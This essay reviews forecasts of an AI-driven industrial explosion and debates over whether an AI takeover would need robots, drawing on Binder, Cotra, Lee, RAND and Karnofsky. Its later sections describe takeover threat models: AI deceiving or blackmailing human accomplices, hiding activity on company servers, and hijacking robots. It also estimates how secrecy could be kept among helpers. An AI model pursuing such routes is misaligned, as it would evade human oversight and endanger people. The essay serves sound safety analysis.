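Every doubling needs more metal, and miners have already used much of the richest ore. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* examines the supply metal by metal. Iron, the most important, is plentiful. Copper is harder to supply. Today's ore contains roughly 0.5% copper, but miners would have to turn to ore with about 0.37% if the economy doubled and 0.15% if it grew tenfold. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take hundreds of times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace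 much of the copper with aluminium, though this would make motors about 1.3 times as large. Because mining is such a small part of the economy, Binder expects costlier metals to reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first few doublings.

Oil is a more serious limit. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Building an economy twice today's size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and building one five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Growth beyond the first doubling or two would therefore require other energy sources. With solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs, Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one.

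An industry that runs entirely on solar power also can't double faster than its panels recover the energy used to make them, which takes about a year with current technology. Another reader of the LessWrong version replied that some living plants double within days, so physics doesn't fix the limit at a year. That may be relevant in the distant future, but it doesn't remove the limit on the early doublings.

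Computer chips could also hold growth back. One commenter on Binder's technical version doubted that any amount of money could quickly expand an industry with such complex machines and long delivery times. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but said he hadn't studied them in detail. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of up to 10,000, so the size of the problem is very uncertain.

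### Which work would still need people?

Robots can't yet do most of the jobs needed to build more robots, and repairs are among the hardest. Binder agrees that current AI is not close to AGI, but asks what would happen if AI reached it. Rapid growth would not require robots to do every job, because an economy can build more factories without automating medicine or babysitting.

Suppose one task in twenty still needed a person. Binder argues that the people freed from the other nineteen could all do the remaining one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is correct if anyone can do the remaining task, but if the task is repairing high-voltage equipment, which takes years to learn, production will stall long before it has grown twentyfold.

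A forum post sharing Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables can show what would follow from full automation, but the case for expecting it has to come from evidence about robots.

### Do organisations set the pace?

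Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They write about AI in general rather than robots, but the argument applies at least as well to a factory, which needs land, permits, a grid connection and insurance before it can produce anything.

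Binder replies that slow adoption would delay the explosion by only a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Regulation would also slow it, but if one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States and China both held back, another country would still be tempted by the profits. Binder adds that companies adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet.

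This reply works for a delay that happens once. Suppose production can double every year, but society first needs three years to get used to the idea. After ten years, output has grown 128-fold instead of 1,024-fold. If every doubling has to wait an extra year for permits and grid connections, the doubling time becomes two years and output grows only 32-fold. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest for obstacles that recur with each new plant, and automation alone doesn't remove those. The spread of chatbots is also weak evidence about factories, because anyone can open a chatbot in a browser, whereas robots remain rare in American firms decades after the first ones went on sale.

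### Who would buy the output?

Many economists expect much slower growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that standard theory allows the economy to double every year, but they list five conditions that must all hold, including fast automation across the whole economy, buyers for the output and continued spending on machine-made goods. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They have publicly bet that American output per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033.

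The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Moll and Imas discuss gross domestic product (GDP), which values goods at their prices, while Binder counts physical output without converting it to GDP. If machines become plentiful and cheap, their number could double while people spend most of their money on things that machines can't provide, such as land or human company. GDP might then grow far more slowly than the number of machines.

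Even physical output may lack buyers. A commenter on Binder's technical version asked who would want a new car every other day. Others replied that an arms race has no natural limit and that machines can be made to produce more machines. Rapid growth therefore seems more likely if governments or companies compete for power than if factories only serve consumers.

Supporters of explosive growth sometimes cite the Industrial Revolution, when British growth per person rose about fifteenfold, from 0.07% to 1.02% a year. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, finds this misleading because growth had fluctuated so much beforehand that single years at ten times the average were fairly common. Today, an acceleration equally large relative to normal fluctuations would bring growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8% a year. Binder's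 calculation doesn't use the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, so this finding doesn't affect it.

### What it could do to national power

If industry doubles every year, a country that starts two years before an equal rival will produce four times as much. Binder expects such a country to outproduce its rival in every kind of weapon, needing no workers to make them and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A small state with enough raw materials could become stronger than a populous one. The advantage would be smaller during the first doubling, which takes 4.3 years, because a two-year lead would then give only about 40% more output.

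In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. If other countries' output stayed constant, a country with a quarter of world output would have to triple its production to match them. That would take 1.6 years if its output doubled every year, but between five and six years in Binder's transition model.

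They also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a technological lead of 30 years, presumably because an economy that grows by 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double. But a larger economy doesn't necessarily have more advanced technology. India's economy is several times as large as Sweden's, yet India isn't decades ahead in technology.

Automation could also change the balance of power within a country. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some influence over them. Binder compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can therefore ignore its people. The comparison isn't a prediction that every such state would become a dictatorship, and Binder stresses that the same machines could build houses and hospitals.

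Davidson and MacAskill think that authoritarian states might have a structural advantage, and that one of them could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race that follows. Another Forethought essay, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, argues that if growth depends on expanding chip production as well as improving software, China and the Gulf states could play a larger part because they have strong industry and permissive regulation. According to the essay, this kind of growth would also probably spread power across more companies and countries than a race in software alone.

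China leads in both factory robots and humanoids, and its new plants can open more than a year sooner than most Western ones. If the number of robots doubled every year, a Chinese plant that opened 16 months earlier could multiply its output about 2.5 times before its Western competitor made anything.

These facts suggest that the advantage lies with industrial countries that issue permits quickly, more than with authoritarian ones. Many authoritarian states have little industry, and the United States greatly expanded its arms production during the Second World War while remaining a democracy. An authoritarian government can seize land and override local objections more easily, but a democracy that treats the race as an emergency can also direct investment and speed up permits.

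## Whether an AI takeover would need robots

A fully automated industry could run without people, and so could an AI that controlled it. Today's AI can't, because people mine the metals, make the chips and repair the power lines it depends on. Whether it could take over the world anyway depends partly on what a takeover means. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The physical means required differ a great deal:

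| Outcome | Meaning | Physical means |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI kills very many people or wrecks essential infrastructure | One way to do the damage, such as a hacked power grid, a pathogen or hijacked vehicles |
| Lasting control | No person or organisation can stop or correct the AI | Protected servers and electricity, with people or robots to maintain them |
| Survival without people | AI keeps running and multiplying after every human has died | Machines that do all the physical work, from mining to chipmaking |

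*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the American research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI. This definition includes incidents that people could still reverse. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra sets a much stricter test for "unrecoverable" loss of control, which requires the AI to withstand even a highly coordinated attempt by the US military to destroy it or regain control of it. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

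### Why extinction would require self-sufficient AI

If AI killed everyone while it still needed people, it would soon stop working too. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, therefore proposes watching for the point at which AI systems and the machines that sustain them could keep running and multiplying if all humans were gone. To avoid shutting down, they would have to maintain and eventually replace power stations, buildings and chips. To multiply, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres.

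If people still built and maintained the power stations, even an AI that knew how to do that work might not get robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra sees it as an advantage that her definition depends on deployment as well as skill, because forecasters then have to say how quickly they expect companies to automate.

Her argument assumes that the AI must survive to achieve its goal, but a terrorist could give an AI a goal it could achieve without surviving. RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk suggests that even this AI would probably need to outlast most of its victims. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen killing 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. Isolated communities would shut themselves off, so the AI would have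 to keep hunting for survivors after society had collapsed. By then the infrastructure it depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to a passage of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

The study's climate scenario may be an exception. A few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, and because they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, they would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped. But making them secretly on an industrial scale would require either a large unwitting workforce or automated chemical plants. Nuclear war, the other scenario, would probably leave survivors even if AI launched all the warheads in the world, which number more than 12,000.

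In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She put the chance of it existing by the end of 2026 at 2.5%, and the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control by then at 0.5%. The main way she thought it could arrive that early was for an AI better than the top human experts in every field to work out how to sustain itself with roughly 10,000 humanoids or other existing machines. Makers now ship more humanoids than that every quarter, so there are already enough robots for this scenario, but no AI that capable yet.

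### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

"Automated" can describe anything from machines that barely manage alone to machines that people only hinder. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three milestones according to what happens to an industry's output when its people leave:

- **Adequacy** is the point at which machines can produce anything at all by themselves. Farming hasn't reached it, because tractors and harvesters would stand still if all farm work by people stopped.
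- **Parity** is the point at which removing the AI would cost more output than removing the people. In AI research, this would mean having the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of today's thousands.
- **Supremacy** is the point at which removing the people would raise output. Chess is already there, since a person who teams up with a chess program contributes nothing and slows it down.

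These milestones can be far apart. On a hypothetical farm, workers and machines together harvest 100 tonnes, while the workers alone would harvest 8 tonnes.

| Stage | Harvest without people | Loss without people | Loss without machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 tonnes | 100% | 92% |
| Adequacy | 1 tonne | 99% | 92% |
| Parity | 9 tonnes | 91% | 92% |
| Supremacy | over 100 tonnes | none | at least 92% |

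The farm reaches parity when its machines can bring in 9 tonnes without people. Parity is therefore easy to reach in an industry that already relies heavily on machines, and people may still be responsible for most of the output at that point. Adequacy matters more for extinction, because an AI that had killed everyone would only need to replace its equipment faster than it wore out, not match today's output.

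Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may already have reached it. She expects it within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating the production of chips, power and robots would then "mainly" require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

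Epoch AI thinks that even with unlimited demand, manufacturers would need about three years to reach an output of 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year. Cotra's last milestone, supremacy in AI production, goes well beyond bare self-sufficiency. She writes that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

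Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered driverless cars and delivery robots for years, thinks Cotra's dates are decades too early. In their discussion, he puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never arrives.

Lee bases his forecast largely on past disappointments. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, were already bringing students lunch. He wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon, which Lee suspects is due to maintenance costs and thin margins. He expects that once somebody builds a humanoid with all the abilities of a human body, producing 100 million to a billion cheap and easily repaired ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

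#### Repair

A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. Lee contrasts it with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will find it worth using.

Without people, other robots would have to do the repairs, and they would break down too. The size of the fleet then depends on how much robot labour each repair takes, including the labour of making the spare part:

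Robots needed = robots' worth of useful work ÷ (1 − repair hours ÷ working hours between breakdowns)

Suppose an AI needs the useful work of a million robots, and each robot runs for a week, or 168 hours, before it breaks down. If each repair takes 17 hours of robot labour, the AI needs about 1.1 million robots. If it takes 84 hours, the AI needs 2 million. If it takes 168 hours, the robots would spend all their time repairing one another, and no fleet would be large enough. An AI could therefore cope with weekly breakdowns if repairs were quick. Lee concedes that an AI needing only a thousand robots could get by with such robots by constantly repairing or replacing them.

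#### Unwritten knowledge

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating chip production is profitable. AI may also become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that chip factories would gain much from more automation, since he assumes that most of their routine work is already automated and people stay mainly to fix what goes wrong.

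An AI without people would have to learn to restart chip production before its existing chips wore out. If those chips lasted five years on average and restarting production took twenty, it would run out long before it could make new ones. Cotra's second reply therefore works only if AI learns much faster than the people in Lee's example. Her first reply avoids this time limit, but it has to hold for every supplier, including makers of obscure chemicals and spare parts, which have much less reason to automate than a chip factory does. She expects general-purpose robots to do the work at those suppliers.

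#### Tasks that need someone on site

Many physical jobs come up rarely and in inconvenient places. Lee mentions replacing cable on telephone poles, connecting fibres in crawl spaces and fixing whatever a robot can't handle at a mine in Chile. Robots might do 99% of the work at each site, but a person has to be there for the rest.

Work spread across distant sites requires far more people. Suppose 200,000 mines, substations and other sites each need one hour of human work a day, which adds up to only 25,000 full-time jobs. If somebody has to live within reach of every site, the AI depends on 200,000 people. A general-purpose robot at each site could replace them, but it would stand idle most of the day, so a company that employs people has little reason to buy it. This supports Lee's view that ordinary commercial automation may stop short of self-sufficiency. An AI preparing to do without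 people might buy the robots anyway.

#### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their software, while Lee is more doubtful about their hardware. They also disagree about what companies will build. Cotra expects the automation of physical work to follow the path of office work, where specialised programs came first and broadly trained models then took over many tasks at about the same time. Lee expects companies to keep buying cheap specialised machines and to pay people to carry parts to them, unload driverless trucks and do repairs.

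He also distrusts extrapolations of reliability. By his account, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

#### How many people does AI need now?

Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but neither derives the number. Cotra would like somebody to map every step in the chain behind AI and record what people and robots do at each one.

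Cotra and Lee differ more about how far the number of people needed could fall before it reaches zero. Cotra asks whether millions of robots might soon need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks they would need more because the sites are scattered, but he is unsure whether the minimum would be millions, tens of millions or even hundreds of millions. He accepts that an AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

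#### What would change their minds

| | Would suggest an earlier date | Would suggest a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Robots of any kind take over more tasks in chip and power production | General-purpose robotics stagnates |
| Lee | The number of humanoids rises rapidly, even if they are mediocre | Robotics advances quickly but companies buy few humanoids |

Both also want to track the quality of robot hands or bodies, and Lee is especially interested in cost and ease of repair. He thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most jobs if engineers fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

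The evidence from 2026 somewhat favours Cotra. The Ember-0 results show that general-purpose robotics didn't stagnate, and humanoid shipments more than doubled, the kind of growth Lee said would count against him. But most of those robots went to laboratories, shows and data collection, and makers publish almost nothing about repairs. Nobody has yet made Cotra's map, so there is no good measure of how quickly AI's supply chain is automating.

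### Would a catastrophe need robots?

AI could do enormous damage through computers alone. In a RAND crisis exercise called "Robot Insurgency", participants advised an imaginary American president after a cyberattack. The attackers turned out to be uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies and armies. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

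Making a pathogen requires physical work in a laboratory, but people can do it. RAND's extinction study found that AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to make and spread one, according to The Sociable. If a terrorist group used AI for advice, its members would do the physical work.

Robots would add ways to cause harm. Another RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. It describes a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks while other vehicles block the roads to emergency services. The attack would endanger a million people and disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity.

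The type of robot matters as much as the number. A hijacked robot vacuum can do very little, while a hijacked humanoid could do most of what an intruder could. Vermeer and colleagues therefore recommend giving each robot only the strength, sensors and computing power its job requires. They also suggest allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. That would make it harder to hijack robots wirelessly, but it wouldn't stop a malicious update that the maker had unknowingly approved. Vermeer and colleagues accept that in most settings the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks.

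### Could AI take control through people?

To keep control after an attack, an AI would have to protect its servers and keep them running. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, argued in 2022 on his blog Cold Takes that AI could do this without bodies of its own. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal in number to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money, find security holes and recruit people through payment, promises, deception or blackmail.

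In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent servers and buy property for the AI, so that its headquarters legally belongs to people and the authorities have trouble recognising the danger. A company's AI could also appear to be working normally while using the company's servers for something else. Karnofsky compares this to hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet attacking the Earth using only the internet. He calls the details speculative. In some versions the AI does eventually use machines, either robots to build military equipment or drones that people have already put under its control.

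In Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), Lee questioned whether an AI could recruit the accomplices it would need. He argued that people trust old friends and those they meet in person, and an AI would be neither. It might trick someone into sending money, but its accomplices would have to work for months or years and keep the secret from their families.

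His objection depends on how much the helpers know. If each of *n* helpers independently has a probability *r* of going to the police, then:

Chance that nobody reports the plan = (1 − *r*) ^ *n*

If a plan has 100 accomplices and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, it stays secret 37% of the time, and with 1,000 accomplices it almost never does. But a technician who repairs a cooling system for an ordinary-looking company has nothing to report. If each helper's chance of reporting the plan is 0.01%, a plan with 1,000 helpers stays secret 90% of the time. Wages wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, because paying 10,000 people $100,000 a year costs $1 billion, which many large companies spend on staff. Lee's objection is convincing for openly criminal work but much less so for routine maintenance.

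Cotra concedes that AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. AI might also reach self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing people into building the robots it lacked. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place.

She also thinks a very advanced AI might skip humanoids and instead direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a technology like this, but thinks it could take decades. In his 2023 essay he pointed out that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of a nuclear bomb in 1939, couldn't build one alone. That took the Manhattan Project, with its tens of thousands of workers and billions of dollars, and President Truman,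 not the physicists, decided how to use the result. A brilliant design isn't enough, though an AI with hundreds of millions of copies would need far fewer human scientists than the Manhattan Project did.

### Is human labour a safeguard?

If AI needs people, people may have some power over it. Lee put this most strongly in 2023, when he wrote that "AI needs us more than we need it". He proposed keeping people in charge of power plants, factories and weapons, and disconnecting the computers that control critical equipment from the internet. He expected any AI takeover to happen gradually over several decades, which would leave time to change course.

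Human workers protect people because they can refuse to maintain a dangerous system and can repair the damage it does. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 200,000 people in Ukraine, and utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. Vermeer and colleagues worry that if robots took over such work, trained people might be scarce in a future emergency. Automation could therefore weaken this protection long before AI could survive without people.

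Workers would find it difficult to stop an AI takeover by refusing to cooperate. People depend on the same power grid as the data centres, so shutting it down would hurt them as well. Millions of workers would also have to recognise the danger and act together, while the AI could offer higher pay to anyone who stayed. An AI that needs workers has a reason to keep them alive but no reason to let them decide anything, so its dependence on human labour is a fairly good safeguard against extinction but a poor one against lasting AI control.

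Humans could also lose control without a sudden attack. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson warn that pervasive automation can lead to "gradual disempowerment", and that putting AI into physical machines may make the AI much harder to shut off.

#### How long would it last?

Suppose AI now depends on 30 million people and that number halves at regular intervals. It would fall below one after about 25 halvings. For this to happen in ten years, the outer limit of Cotra's "more likely than not", the number would have to halve about every five months. For it to happen in 50 years, Lee's median, the number would have to halve about every two years.

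| People AI still needs | If self-sufficient in 10 years | If self-sufficient in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | after 2 years | after 10 years |
| 10,000 | after 5 years | after 23 years |
| 1,000 | after 6 years | after 30 years |
| None | after 10 years | after 50 years |

The safeguard would fail well before the last row. Cotra notes that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to sustain it. In this example, AI reaches that point four years before self-sufficiency on the fast schedule and twenty years before it on the slow one.

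The real decline is unlikely to be so regular. The number could level off for decades if the remaining tasks are as awkward as Lee expects, or it could collapse within a few years once one general-purpose robot can do most of them. The number also depends on how much AI has to keep running. A small group of AI systems in one well-stocked data centre would need far fewer people to run for a few years than the whole AI industry does.

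Governments and companies could try to prolong AI's dependence on human workers, for example by keeping trained crews at power stations. But once AI has the necessary abilities, Cotra expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay its widespread use in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers adopt technology eagerly and face little regulation. That is believable for chip design, but less so for mines and power grids, which need permits and have owners outside the industry.

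Cotra also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody can tell whether AI still needs the remaining human workers. Operators could reduce this uncertainty by recording how long each power station, chip factory and data centre runs before a person has to step in.
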